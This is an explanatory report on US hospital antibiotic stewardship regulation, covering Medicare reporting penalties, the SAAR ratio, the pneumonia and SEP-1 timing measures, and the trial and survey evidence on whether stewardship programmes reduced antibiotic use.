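CMS added the last row in 2025. It helps hospitals that send samples to an outside laboratory and get the results as a fax or scanned page, which software cannot read into the right fields.

The 1997 guidelines suggested that laboratories leave results for powerful drugs off their reports to doctors, but this stewardship technique may also keep those results from NHSN. CDC does not accept this as grounds for an exclusion. It advises hospitals to let the full results reach the health record and hide them from doctors there, though it will take incomplete data from a hospital that cannot do this.

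### What a hospital loses by not reporting

A hospital needs 80 of the programme's 105 possible points, according to Quality Reporting Center's *CY 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Requirements* (2026). The two antibiotic measures share 25 points with four other public health measures, but answering "No" to either antibiotic measure reduces the hospital's score for the whole programme to zero.

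Under the programme's manual (CMS, 2026), an ordinary hospital that fails to meet the requirements loses 75% of its annual percentage increase in Medicare's inpatient rates for one year. If a critical access hospital fails to meet them, Medicare pays it 100% of its reasonable costs instead of the usual 101%.

CMS raised its rates by 2.3% for fiscal 2027, based on an estimated 3.2% rise in hospitals' costs less 0.9 points for productivity (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). The penalty is three-quarters of the 3.2%, or 2.4 percentage points (*Medicare IPPS Proposed Rule*, 2026, a summary of the April draft). On the final figures, a penalised hospital's rate would fall by 0.1% while other hospitals' rates rose by 2.3%. A penalised hospital with $100 million in base Medicare payments would lose about $2.4 million. A critical access hospital with $10 million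 in Medicare costs would lose $100,000.

These sums are small compared with the loss of all Medicare payment, but CMS can impose them without inspecting the hospital or judging its stewardship team. It can also grant exceptions of up to five years for significant hardship.

The fiscal 2027 rule kept the antibiotic reporting requirement. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) lists both measures as required in 2027 and 2028, with the same 80-point minimum. From 2027 they will share their 25 points with a seventh measure, on recording the identifiers of implanted devices. A hospital can satisfy the device measure even if it answers "No", so CMS is stricter about antibiotic data. The federal health technology office has also proposed revising the certification rules for the software that sends these data, but had not finalised the change by 4 August 2026. HFMA notes that hospitals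 would need certified software either way.

The payment increase doesn't depend on how much antibiotic a hospital uses. A hospital that doubled its use of meropenem and reported every dose would receive its full increase, while one that halved its use but never managed to upload its data would lose 2.4 points.

### What counts as a day of therapy

The basic unit is the antimicrobial day, the official name for a day of therapy. CDC's *Antimicrobial Use and Resistance (AUR) Module* (2026) counts one whenever a patient receives any amount of a particular drug on a calendar day. Two doses of vancomycin on Monday count as one day of therapy, and a second drug given that day adds another. The count must come from the record of what nurses gave, because patients don't receive every dose that doctors order.

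To compare units of different sizes, CDC divides antimicrobial days by "days present". A patient who arrives on Monday and leaves on Wednesday contributes three days present. The usual rate is antimicrobial days per 1,000 days present.

Counting drugs in this way has some odd effects. Dalbavancin stays active in the body for a week or more, but a single dose counts as one day. For an abdominal infection, ceftriaxone plus metronidazole counts as two days of therapy for each day of treatment, while piperacillin-tazobactam, a broader drug that covers the same bacteria on its own, counts as one. A doctor who wanted only to lower the total would choose the broader drug. CDC partly deals with this by reporting separate figures for groups of drugs.

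### From 620 antibiotic days to a ratio of 1.24

Raw rates are a poor way to compare hospitals because an intensive care unit uses more antibiotics than a maternity ward. CDC therefore calculates the Standardized Antimicrobial Administration Ratio (SAAR), which is observed use divided by predicted use. If a ward reports 620 antimicrobial days and CDC's model predicts 500, the SAAR is 620 ÷ 500 = 1.24, so the ward used 24% more than predicted.

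The prediction comes from a statistical model fitted to the data that hospitals across the country sent to NHSN for 2023. There is a separate model for each group of drugs. CDC's *NHSN’s Guide to the Standardized Antimicrobial Administration Ratio (SAAR)* prints the estimates, so anyone can rebuild a prediction. Take a medical ward in a general hospital with no medical school, and the broad-spectrum drugs that doctors mainly use for infections caught in hospital:

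| Characteristic | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.9392 |
| Medical ward | +2.1105 |
| General acute care hospital | +0.4214 |
| Five or more intensive care beds in the hospital | +0.2593 |
| Average stay of 2.8 days or more | +0.0909 |
| No medical school affiliation | +0.0446 |
| **Total** | **−2.0125** |

The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so the predicted rate is e raised to the power −2.0125, or about 0.134 antimicrobial days for each day present. A busy ward might have 3,740 days present in three months. Multiplying the unrounded rate by 3,740 gives the 500 predicted days.

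The type of unit matters far more than anything else in the table. If the hospital had registered the same ward as a medical intensive care unit, the predicted number of days would have been about 1,300 and the ratio 0.48. If it had registered the ward as a neurology ward, the prediction would have been about 240 and the ratio about 2.6. A hospital that misclassifies a ward can therefore appear to have a serious problem, or none, without any change in its prescribing.

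### Why a high ratio does not prove misuse

Everything in the table describes the ward or the hospital. CDC confirms that the 2023 models include no variables for individual patients and do not adjust for the resistance data that the same hospitals must now send. The models therefore cannot distinguish a medical ward full of frail patients with resistant infections from one whose patients mostly have chest pain. The type of unit accounts for some of the difference in severity but leaves much of it unexplained.

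On the example ward, three people with cystic fibrosis and bad lung infections, each on meropenem and intravenous tobramycin for 20 days, could account for all 120 excess antimicrobial days, and all of that treatment might be good. CDC tests each ratio for statistical significance, as its *How will my SAARs change* describes, and the difference between 620 and 500 would very probably be significant. That would make chance an unlikely explanation, but the hospital still would not know whether the cause was its patients or its doctors.

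A ratio of 1.0 means that a ward used antibiotics about as much as similar wards did nationally in 2023. CDC has estimated that about 30% of hospital antibiotics are unnecessary or suboptimal, so a ward could match the average and still prescribe many antibiotics poorly. A low ratio may mean that some patients went without drugs they needed.

CDC describes the SAAR as "not a definitive measure" of appropriate use, and for that reason it does not set targets. It does provide a tool that converts a hospital's own target into a number of antimicrobial days to cut. A team that wanted to bring the example ward down to a SAAR of 1.10 would need to cut 70 days. A pharmacist would then have to read patients' records to find out which days of treatment, if any, were unnecessary.

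### The public measure that CMS floated in 2016

In spring 2016, CMS suggested adding antibiotic use to its Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program, which publishes measures of hospitals' care. Evans (2016), in *CMS Proposes Rule to Collect Hospital Antibiotic Use Data*, reported that hospitals would send their data through NHSN and could then compare their prescribing with national benchmarks. CMS took comments until 17 June.

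CMS never added antibiotic use to the quality reporting programme, and it does not appear in HFMA's list of the programme's measures through fiscal 2031. CMS did require the data six years after first raising the idea, but under a different programme, in which a hospital only has to confirm that it sent them.

This choice was defensible given the weaknesses of the SAAR, because a hospital near the bottom of a published ranking might have held back drugs that its patients needed. However, it means that patients and insurers cannot see which hospitals use antibiotics unusually heavily. CMS also had a recent example of a published antibiotic measure affecting doctors' decisions.

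### Four hours to treat pneumonia

In the early 2000s, CMS and the Joint Commission began measuring how often patients admitted with pneumonia received their first antibiotic within four hours of arriving. From fiscal 2005, hospitals had to report this measure and nine others to receive their full increase in Medicare payments, and CMS published the scores.

Respectable evidence supported the measure. Houck, Bratzler and colleagues (2004), in *Timing of Antibiotic Administration and Outcomes for Medicare Patients Hospitalized With Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, studied 13,771 patients who had not taken antibiotics before arriving at hospital. Of those treated within four hours, 11.6% died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. But the study was observational, and patients treated late often have pneumonia that is hard to recognise. An old person who arrives confused and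 without a fever may wait longer for a diagnosis and is also more likely to die, however quickly they get antibiotics.

Hard cases like this were common. Mark Metersky and colleagues (2006) had reviewers read the records of 86 Medicare patients with pneumonia, and in 22% of them the diagnosis was uncertain enough to justify delaying treatment. A hospital could score near 100% only by treating such patients before its doctors knew what was wrong.

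Two studies suggest that some hospitals did so. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) compared patients whom one hospital admitted with pneumonia in 2003, when the target was eight hours, and in 2005, when it was four. The share treated within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, while the share still diagnosed with pneumonia at discharge fell from 76% to 59%. *Antibiotic Timing and Errors in Diagnosing Pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) found that patients diagnosed under the four-hour target had 39% lower odds of meeting standard criteria for the disease, even though the average time to the first dose had hardly changed.

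Both studies compared two periods at very few hospitals, and other things may have changed between them. Friedberg, Mehrotra and Linder (2009) looked for the same effect in a national survey of emergency departments, but hospitals that scored well on timing had no higher rates of pneumonia diagnosis or antibiotic use among patients with respiratory symptoms. The harm was probably real in some emergency departments but too uneven to show up nationally.

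CMS nevertheless lengthened the timing measure's limit to six hours, allowed hospitals to leave out patients whose doctors had recorded uncertainty about the diagnosis, and dropped the measure in 2012.

### The sepsis bundle

Three years later CMS adopted another measure with a clock. SEP-1, which took effect in October 2015, covers adults with severe sepsis or septic shock. The clock starts when the record shows a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation (such as a fast pulse and fast breathing) and a failing organ. The hospital then has three hours to do the following:

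- measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen
- take blood cultures before giving antibiotics
- give broad-spectrum antibiotics

If the first lactate result is high, staff must repeat the test within six hours. Patients with very low blood pressure or very high lactate also need a large volume of fluid, and those who do not respond need drugs to raise their blood pressure. SEP-1 is scored all or nothing, so a hospital that gives the right antibiotic after 40 minutes but misses a required second lactate test fails that case.

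The argument for speed is stronger for sepsis than for pneumonia. Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals, where state rules already required a similar bundle. Each extra hour staff took to complete the steps due within three hours was associated with 4% higher odds of death. Giving fluids sooner showed no clear association with the odds of death.

Sepsis has no definitive test, and many patients who seem to have it turn out not to. In a Dutch study of 2,579 patients admitted to intensive care with presumed sepsis, Klein Klouwenberg and colleagues (2015) concluded afterwards that 13% had no infection and another 30% had only a possible one. These patients were already very ill, so the share without an infection could well be higher in emergency departments, where SEP-1's time limits usually start.

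IDSA, which in 2014 had asked CMS to make stewardship compulsory, became one of SEP-1's main critics. In a 2021 position paper (Rhee, Chiotos and colleagues), it accepted immediate antibiotics for septic shock, where delay is most dangerous. It thought doctors often had time to run tests first when they suspected sepsis without shock, and it asked CMS to remove those patients from the measure.

### Did SEP-1 save lives or increase antibiotic use?

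Barbash and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After the Introduction of the Medicare Sepsis Performance Measure (SEP-1)*, examined 54,225 cases at 11 hospitals in one health system. Two years after the measure began, the step that had increased most was lactate testing, a cheap blood test that is not itself a treatment. Testing within three hours was 23.7 percentage points higher than earlier trends predicted. Prompt antibiotic use was only 4.7 points higher, and deaths had not changed.

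A larger study by Rhee and colleagues (2021) covered 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. It too found a jump in lactate testing and no effect on deaths. Doctors used more broad-spectrum antibiotics over the period, but the rise began before SEP-1 and did not speed up afterwards. This weakens the claim that the measure drove overuse, at least among patients doctors already suspected had sepsis. The finding is weaker evidence about patients whom doctors would not have suspected of having sepsis without SEP-1.

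Defenders of the measure rely mainly on *Effects of Compliance With the Early Management Bundle (SEP-1) on Mortality Changes Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Sepsis* (Townsend et al., 2022). The study matched patients whose care met every step with similar patients whose care did not. Within 30 days, 21.8% of the first group and 27.5% of the second had died, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. Stricter matching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points, which would still be a very large benefit.

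The gap probably overstates the bundle's effect. Staff can complete every step more easily for a patient with an obvious infection than for one with kidney failure, a confusing history and three possible diagnoses, and billing and chart data capture that difference poorly. If the bundle cut deaths by four or five points, deaths should also have fallen as hospitals followed it more often, but the before-and-after studies did not find this. A systematic review of 17 studies by James Ford and colleagues (2025) found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths.

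The best evidence for sepsis mandates comes from New York. Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared the state with four others that had no mandate, and by the end of the study sepsis mortality in New York was 3.2 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. *C. difficile* infections also fell relative to the other states, whereas a surge in needless antibiotics should have raised them. But New York had unusually high sepsis mortality to begin with, and it let hospitals write their own protocols. A mandate may work better when doctors help design it.

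### What SEP-1 is worth to a hospital now

SEP-1 remains in force. HFMA lists it in the quality reporting programme for every year through fiscal 2031. A hospital that does not meet that programme's requirements loses a quarter of its annual payment increase, or 0.8 percentage points at the fiscal 2027 rate.

Since fiscal 2026, a hospital's SEP-1 score has also affected its payments, because CMS added the measure to its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program. The programme withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. SEP-1 is one of many measures in the formula, so it determines only a small share of the money. According to CMS, the fiscal 2027 rule changed only some mortality measures in that programme. The same rule adds readmissions after sepsis to a separate penalty programme, and this will affect payments from fiscal 2030.

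Medicare bases part of hospitals' pay on how reliably they give antibiotics quickly, but doesn't reward them for using fewer. The closest it comes to offsetting this incentive is counting *C. difficile* infections towards a 1% payment cut for the quarter of hospitals with the worst record on complications and infections.

### The patients whom the clock never counted

Both timing measures scored hospitals on patients who left with a diagnosis of pneumonia or sepsis, but doctors had to decide how to treat everyone who might have had either condition. A longer time limit could not fix this mismatch.

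A patient might arrive breathless, with a fast pulse and slightly raised lactate, and could have either pneumonia with sepsis or heart failure. If the doctor waits for a clearer scan and the patient turns out to have sepsis, the hospital may fail the measure for that case. If the doctor gives piperacillin-tazobactam at once and the patient turns out to have heart failure, the case never enters the measure because the discharge diagnosis is different. Only waiting can hurt the hospital's score, so a doctor who cares about the score will treat immediately.

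Doctors needed to judge how likely an infection was and how dangerous a delay in treatment would be. CMS could not measure that judgement, so it measured how quickly patients were treated. Speed is a fair substitute when the diagnosis is obvious, but in doubtful cases the time limit pushed doctors to start treatment before they had made the judgement.

The SAAR has the reverse defect. It counts the antibiotic given to the patient with heart failure but doesn't record who was infected, so a hospital could improve its ratio by treating too few people. Tying payment to both numbers would at least penalise hospitals financially for both overtreatment and undertreatment. Someone would still have to read the record to find out whether this patient should have had the drug.

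## What changed once nearly every hospital had a programme

By 2023 almost every US hospital had a stewardship programme, yet patients were as likely to be on an antibiotic as they had been in 2015. This is puzzling because randomised trials show that stewardship methods can shorten treatment and lead doctors to prescribe narrower-spectrum drugs, with no sign of extra deaths. One reason is that the national surveys measure the share of patients on an antibiotic, which many of the trials were not designed to reduce. Another is that many hospitals' programmes do much less than the teams in the trials did.

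### Trials of particular methods

The largest collection of evidence is a Cochrane review, a systematic review that follows a strict published method. *Interventions to Improve Antibiotic Prescribing Practices for Hospital Inpatients* (Peter Davey and colleagues, 2017) covers 221 studies, including 58 randomised trials. The interventions included approval rules, audit with feedback, reminders, and blood tests that help rule out bacterial infection.

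In the trials that measured adherence to the hospital's antibiotic policy, treatment followed the policy for 58% of patients in the intervention groups and 43% of the others. The interventions shortened treatment by an average of 1.95 days, from about 11 days. About 11% of patients died in each group, across 28 trials with nearly 16,000 patients. The reviewers had high certainty in the result on duration and moderate certainty in the result on mortality. They concluded that no more trials were needed to establish that such interventions reduce unnecessary antibiotic use.

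Restricting antibiotics through approval rules worked, but a few weaker studies linked it to delays in treatment and to a loss of trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. Advice worked better when it came with feedback on the doctor's own prescribing, but most of the interventions left out that feedback.

The INSPIRE trials put prescribing advice into the software that doctors use to order drugs. In the pneumonia trial, Shruti Gohil and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare to use prompts or continue routine stewardship. The prompts applied during a patient's first three days in hospital, outside intensive care. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, one that covers resistant bacteria, the software used the patient's record to estimate the risk that such bacteria were causing the pneumonia. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt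 recommended a standard drug, but the doctor could override it. Hospitals in the prompt group also gave doctors education and feedback.

Prompts to doctors reduced days of therapy with extended-spectrum antibiotics by 28.4% compared with routine stewardship. Patients in the two groups stayed in hospital for similar lengths of time and did not differ significantly in how soon they moved to intensive care. A parallel trial in urinary infections found a 17% reduction, and later trials found reductions of 35% for abdominal infections and 28% for skin infections. NIH Collaboratory's *INSPIRE Sees Sustained Reductions in Use of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (2025) reports that these reductions lasted in a follow-up analysis, although prompts often lose their effect as doctors learn to click past them.

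The comparison hospitals in INSPIRE already had stewardship programmes. The prompts went live in 2019, two years after the Joint Commission's standard took effect, so the 28.4% reduction is roughly the effect of adding one well-designed method to the kind of programme accreditors then required. A lot of avoidable extended-spectrum treatment had therefore continued under routine programmes.

INSPIRE depended on a large company with the software and data to build a risk model. In 2018, the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) worked with 402 volunteer hospitals on an approach that a hospital without those resources could copy (Tamma, Miller and colleagues, 2021, *Association of a Safety Program for Improving Antibiotic Use With Antibiotic Use*). Staff attended webinars, and an outside adviser telephoned each hospital at least monthly. AHRQ asked prescribers and stewards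 to complete ten reviews of current patients' antibiotics together in each unit every month.

Antibiotic use fell from 900.7 to 870.4 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, or 3.4%. Fluoroquinolones, which the programme had targeted, accounted for two-thirds of the fall. The study had no randomised control group and began in January, when respiratory infections push antibiotic use up. Tamma and colleagues therefore checked a commercial database of 614 other hospitals over the same months and found no similar fall. Units that completed fewer than ten reviews a month reduced use by only 15.6 days, which could easily have been chance.

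Not every stewardship method works everywhere. CDC's *Antibiotic Use and Stewardship in the United States* (2026) describes two recent trials with different results. In one, stewardship staff helped doctors interpret virus tests and a blood marker of bacterial infection in adults with suspected respiratory infections caught outside hospital. These patients had an average of 4.1 fewer days of antibiotics in hospital than patients who received usual care. In the other, teams at 10 hospitals reviewed the prescriptions patients were about to take home and gave prescribers feedback. Overall prescribing at discharge did not fall and treatment was no shorter, though patients with common, uncomplicated infections more often received the best treatment.

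### Three surveys, and the same half of patients

CDC and ten state programmes ran large surveys of antibiotic use in hospitals in 2011, 2015 and 2023. According to CDC, hospitals took part voluntarily, and each picked one day between May and September. Trained staff then read the records of a random sample of that day's patients and counted those who had received an antimicrobial on the survey day or the day before.

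*Prevalence of Antimicrobial Use in U.S. Acute Care Hospitals, May–September 2011* (Magill, Edwards and colleagues) reported the first of these surveys, which found that half of patients were on an antimicrobial. *Antimicrobial Use in US Hospitals* (Magill, O’Leary and colleagues, 2021) looked at 148 hospitals that took part in both the 2011 and 2015 surveys and found that the share was still about half in 2015.

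In 2023, 215 of 218 hospitals (98.6%) had a stewardship programme, compared with 158 of 199 (79.4%) in 2015, according to CIDRAP's *1 in 2 US hospital patients received an antibiotic in 2023*. In the 151 hospitals that took part in both years, 49.2% of patients were on an antibiotic in 2015 and 49.1% in 2023. Keino and colleagues published the 2023 results in Open Forum Infectious Diseases in July 2026.

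| Share of patients receiving | 2011 to 2015 | 2015 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Any antimicrobial | 49.6% to 50.1% | 49.2% to 49.1% |
| A fluoroquinolone | 11.9% to 10.1% | 9.2% to 2.8% |
| A third- or fourth-generation cephalosporin | 10.7% to 12.2% | 12.3% to 18.6% |
| Any antimicrobial, in neonatal critical care | 32.0% to 22.8% | 23.4% to 17.1% |
| Any antimicrobial, in mother–baby units | 22.9% to 23.6% | 24.4% to 32.8% |

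The two figures for 2015 differ slightly because each comparison uses a different set of hospitals.

Doctors did change what they prescribed. Fluoroquinolone use fell by 70% between 2015 and 2023. These drugs promote *C. difficile* infection and can damage tendons, nerves and the aorta, so the fall probably spared some patients serious harm. But the share of patients on fluoroquinolones dropped by 6.4 percentage points while the share on later-generation cephalosporins rose by 6.3. These similar changes suggest that many doctors replaced one class with the other, although the surveys did not follow individual patients and some patients receive both.

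Whether that was an improvement depends on which cephalosporins doctors prescribed. The category includes ceftriaxone, the narrower drug that the pharmacist recommended in place of meropenem for the confused 89-year-old. It also includes cefepime, which covers *Pseudomonas* and which hospitals try to reserve for more dangerous infections. In the 2015 survey, ceftriaxone made up about two-thirds of the category. If most of the later growth was also ceftriaxone, much of it may reflect doctors following good advice. But cephalosporins also promote *C. difficile* and resistance, and Magill and colleagues had listed their increasing use as a potential concern before 2023.

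The improvement in newborns looks more like a real reduction. Neonatal specialists had adopted a calculator that estimates a baby's risk of early sepsis, so that doctors could avoid treating healthy-looking babies as a precaution. Another study of neonatal intensive care found a smaller share of babies on antibiotics and less use of vancomycin, which stewardship teams had specifically targeted. But Healio's *Antibiotic use falls in NICUs likely due to stewardship efforts* (2023) reported that doctors had replaced cefotaxime with broader cephalosporins after it went off the market, a switch that stewardship teams could not have prevented.

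The rise in antibiotic use in mother–baby units is harder to explain. Some of it may be appropriate, because guidelines recommend preventive antibiotics for caesarean sections and for mothers who carry certain bacteria.

### What a one-day count misses

Keino and colleagues warned against treating the flat total as evidence that stewardship had failed. They thought that large reductions might be hard to achieve as hospital care became more complex, and that "lower [antibiotic use] prevalence alone may not reflect optimized use". CDC has some interest in this reading because it wrote the Core Elements and ran the survey, but the point about the measure is right.

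The survey records whether a patient is on an antibiotic, so its overall figure doesn't change when a patient is switched from a broad drug to a narrower one. If every hospital had installed INSPIRE's pneumonia prompts in 2022 and achieved the same 28.4% reduction, the overall figure for 2023 could still have been 49.1%.

Shorter treatment lowers the survey's count, but by less than it lowers antibiotic use. A patient who spends seven days in hospital and takes antibiotics throughout would be counted on any of those days. If the stewardship team got the treatment stopped after day five, the patient would still count on day six, because the survey includes antibiotics from the day before, and would drop out only on day seven. The patient's antibiotic days would fall by 29%, but the chance of being counted would fall by only 14%. If the patient had instead gone home on day five and the team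 had cancelled two further days of tablets, the survey would have recorded no change.

The comparison of 2011 and 2015 included about 9,200 patients in each year, so chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The 2023 results therefore make it unlikely that the proportion of patients on antibiotics fell by a tenth, but they do not rule out a fall of about 3%.

A better measure would separate the decisions doctors make. Researchers working with the Veterans Health Administration have proposed one that scores hospitals on how often doctors start antibiotics, how soon they stop them and how broad a drug they choose. They applied it to more than 700,000 patients in all 118 of the system's acute care hospitals, according to University of Iowa Internal Medicine's *New framework offers closer look at patterns in hospital antibiotic use* (2026). Daniel Livorsi, one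 of the researchers, said that although every hospital must have a programme, it is very difficult to assess how well one is doing. Like the SAAR, the new measure cannot show whether a particular patient needed the drug.

### Sicker patients and the pandemic

Hospitals now treat many people at home or in outpatient clinics who would once have stayed overnight. The remaining inpatients are probably sicker on average, so a steady 49% could hide better prescribing for each kind of patient. In the 2023 survey, patients in critical care and patients with a ventilator, urinary catheter or central line were more likely to be on antibiotics, even after adjustment for other factors. This shows that sicker patients get more antibiotics, but not that hospitals had more of these patients in 2023 than in 2015, or enough of them to cancel out a real improvement.

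In the same surveys, however, the share of patients with an infection caught through their care fell from 3.2% to 2.6%, according to HealthDay's *2015 to 2023 Saw Decline in Health Care-Associated Infections* (2026). Fewer such infections should mean less need for antibiotics, but the effect would be small because about three-quarters of the patients being treated for infection in 2015 had caught it only outside hospital.

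It is also unlikely that half of hospital patients need antibiotics at any given time. In one-day counts, 32.9% of patients in a European survey in 2016 and 2017 were on an antimicrobial, compared with 42.4% in the United States in 2015. European hospitals may keep patients longer after the worst of an illness is over, which would lower their figure, and some European countries had higher rates than the US. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that US hospitals could have reduced their use.

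Covid-19 probably delayed progress. Use of antibiotics, including ceftriaxone and piperacillin-tazobactam, rose during the peak waves, according to Healio's *Antibiotic use in US hospitals increased during COVID-19 case waves* (2023). Hospitals also moved stewardship staff to other work and suspended routine reviews, just as Medicare's condition took effect in March 2020. The 2023 survey took place in spring and summer, well after the worst waves, so Covid patients can account for little of the 49.1%. Any lasting effect would have come through teams that had not recovered from losing staff or momentum.

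### Programmes that exist mostly on paper

The 98.6% figure came from a questionnaire completed by hospital staff. It includes both a children's hospital with three full-time stewards and a small hospital where a pharmacist looks at a few charts on Fridays. This pattern of nearly universal programmes and unchanged antibiotic use is what we would expect if hospitals treated the Medicare rule as a box to check, as Spellberg worried they would.

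CDC's annual survey gives some support to that view. According to Physician's Weekly, Arjun Srinivasan and colleagues found that the share of hospitals reporting all seven Core Elements rose from 41% in 2014 to 95% in 2021. CDC has since defined a stricter set of six "priorities" within the elements. For example, a physician and a pharmacist should lead the programme together, and the hospital should use preauthorisation or audit and feedback alongside its own treatment guidelines. Only 10% of hospitals met all six in 2021, and CDC reports that the share reached 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

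One priority is to send antibiotic data to NHSN, which Medicare's payment rule has pushed nearly every hospital to do since 2024. So most of the hospitals that still fall short must be missing something else, such as joint leadership or feedback to prescribers. Many of them are close, since 46% of hospitals already met four or five priorities in 2021.

In the AHRQ study, hospitals with full programmes used only slightly less antibiotic than the others. Its researchers identified four components of successful programmes: reviews both before and after prescribing, local guidelines for pneumonia and urinary infections, paid physician and pharmacist leaders, and quarterly tracking of antibiotic use. At the start of the study, the 32 hospitals that had all four used 876.5 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, against 903.9 at the rest. This 3% difference was not adjusted for how ill the patients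 were, and those 32 hospitals may have had sicker patients. Even so, weak programmes probably explain only part of why national antibiotic use stayed flat.

### How many patients a team can reach

Stewardship teams work mostly by reading records and talking to doctors, so their effect depends on how many patients they can review. Sarah Doernberg and colleagues (2018) surveyed 244 programmes and recommended a minimum of one full-time pharmacist and 0.4 of a full-time physician for hospitals with 100 to 300 beds, rising to three pharmacists and one physician above 1,000 beds. CMS used the figures for 100 to 300 beds to estimate what its rule would cost ordinary hospitals, but did not require hospitals to meet them.

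In that survey, each additional half-time post was associated with about 1.5 times the odds that a programme could demonstrate results, such as lower antibiotic use or spending. This association probably overstates the effect of hiring, because the programmes reported their own results and a team that has saved money may find it easier to get another post.

A rough calculation shows why staffing should still matter. CMS's original cost estimate was based on a 124-bed hospital and assumed a quarter of a pharmacist's time, or two hours a day. If 80 beds are occupied, about 40 patients will be on antibiotics. If each review takes 15 minutes, including the phone call, the pharmacist could review eight patients a day. A full-time pharmacist could review about 30.

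This also helps reconcile the trials with the national figures. The Cochrane review found an average reduction of 1.95 days out of 11, or about 18%. If a team has that effect on one treated patient in five, the hospital's antibiotic days fall by about 3.5%, which is close to the AHRQ result and which the national survey could easily miss.

When the AHRQ programme began, a year after the Joint Commission's standard took effect, only 8% of its hospitals (32) had dedicated salary support for both a physician and a pharmacist leader. All 32 also had the other three components, each of which was in place at about a fifth of the hospitals. AHRQ's definition of leadership support was stricter than that of CDC's 2014 survey, which had accepted a written statement from managers in place of salaries.

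By the end of 2018, 74% of the AHRQ hospitals reported all four components, so most had apparently found some money for programme leaders after outsiders asked for it and helped them make the case. These hospitals had volunteered and received advice by phone, and a hospital that starts a programme only because Medicare requires it may respond differently. Nationally in 2021, only about 60% of programme leaders had stewardship in their contract or job description.

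*Antimicrobial stewardship in hospitals* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mosmann-Menezes and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article by researchers in Costa Rica and Brazil, attributes this to how hospitals are organised. Many programmes consist of one or two committed people with little protected time, and their work stops when someone leaves or changes duties. The benefits arrive slowly and often go to others, so managers cut stewardship early when money is short. The article treats US regulation as useful but insufficient, and calls for protected budgets and minimum staffing that varies with hospital size. It also says the evidence leaves little doubt that stewardship works. This is fair for specific methods in well-run trials, but the national surveys do not support it for programmes in general.

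### Remote help for small hospitals

Hiring is hardest for small hospitals, which may not find a specialist at any salary they can afford. In the AHRQ programme, 43% of hospitals had no access to an infectious disease specialist. Hospitals can share a specialist instead. Each morning, a local pharmacist lists the patients on antibiotics, reviews the list by phone or video with a specialist elsewhere, and takes the recommendations to the doctors on the wards. Both the Joint Commission and CMS allow this.

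Edward Stenehjem and colleagues (2018) compared three levels of support in a trial at 15 small hospitals run by Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital system based in Utah. Every hospital received basic education, stewardship tools and access to a hotline staffed by infectious disease specialists. Hospitals in the second group also received more training, and they used local restrictions and audit and feedback for selected drugs. In the third group, audits covered more drugs, and specialists from outside the hospital controlled the use of restricted drugs and reviewed important laboratory results.

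In the third group, total antibiotic use fell by 11% and broad-spectrum use by 24%, while the hospitals with less support saw no clear change. The sample was small, with fifteen hospitals from one hospital system, and the confidence interval for total use almost included no effect. Even so, few other randomised studies bear so directly on what regulators should require. A hospital in the first group could have shown a surveyor training records, guidelines and the name of an expert while its doctors prescribed much as before.

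Remote review has also worked outside that group. Nathan Shively and colleagues (2020) reported that broad-spectrum antibiotic use fell by 24% at two community hospitals in Pennsylvania after remote specialists began working with local pharmacists. The study compared the hospitals only with their earlier records, so other changes may have contributed. The AHRQ programme also found reductions in critical access and rural hospitals, although its estimate for hospitals with 100 beds or fewer was imprecise and could reflect no change.

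### What the mandates can take credit for

The rules very probably increased the number of programmes, though nobody can say exactly by how much. The share of hospitals with all seven Core Elements rose from 41% in 2014 to 76% in 2017, according to Magill and colleagues. Medicare's condition was still a proposal then, so it cannot have caused that rise directly. The Joint Commission's standard, the White House plan and the expectation of a federal rule probably contributed, and some hospitals would have started programmes anyway.

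The best evidence that the Medicare condition itself made a difference comes from small hospitals, many of which the Joint Commission did not inspect. CMS had expected the share of critical access hospitals with all seven elements to level off at 63% without the rule. By 2021, 95% of all hospitals reported having all seven. Critical access hospitals make up more than a fifth of the total, so even if they accounted for the entire remaining 5%, at least three-quarters of them must have had all seven elements. That is well above 63%, though the 63% was only a forecast.

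Some of the increase may reflect changes in how hospitals answered CDC's questions rather than in what they did. In 2014 a hospital risked nothing by telling CDC that it had no stewardship leader. After March 2020 the same answer meant telling a federal agency that the hospital was breaching a Medicare condition. CDC does not enforce that condition, but the person filling in the form might still have worried about admitting a breach.

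The evidence that the mandates improved prescribing is much weaker. Antibiotic use in neonatal critical care fell by 2.3 percentage points a year between 2011 and 2015, before any national requirement, and by 0.8 points a year afterwards. Fluoroquinolone use did fall faster after 2015, but the Food and Drug Administration issued several warnings about the drugs' side effects in those years, and doctors had reason to heed them whether or not their hospital had a stewardship team. A team could have helped by turning the warnings into local rules, but the surveys cannot separate these effects.

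In 2015, before the rules, about half of patients were on antimicrobials both in hospitals with a stewardship team and in those without one, as Magill, O'Leary and colleagues (2018) reported in *Prevalence of Antimicrobial Use in US Hospital Patients, 2011 vs. 2015*. Larger hospitals were more likely to have teams and also treat sicker patients, so the equal figures could hide some benefit. Still, by late 2018, more than a year before Medicare's condition took effect, there was reason to doubt that simply having a team would visibly reduce use.

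The underlying problem is that once Medicare's condition applied to almost every hospital, researchers had no comparison group. They had one between January 2017 and March 2020, when the Joint Commission required programmes at the hospitals it accredited and many others faced no such rule. Researchers could have compared how antibiotic use changed in the two groups, much as Kahn and colleagues compared New York, which had a sepsis mandate, with other states. But hospitals were still sending their antibiotic data to NHSN voluntarily, and those that did were unlikely to be typical. Medicare made reporting a condition of full payment only in 2024, almost four years after it required the programmes.

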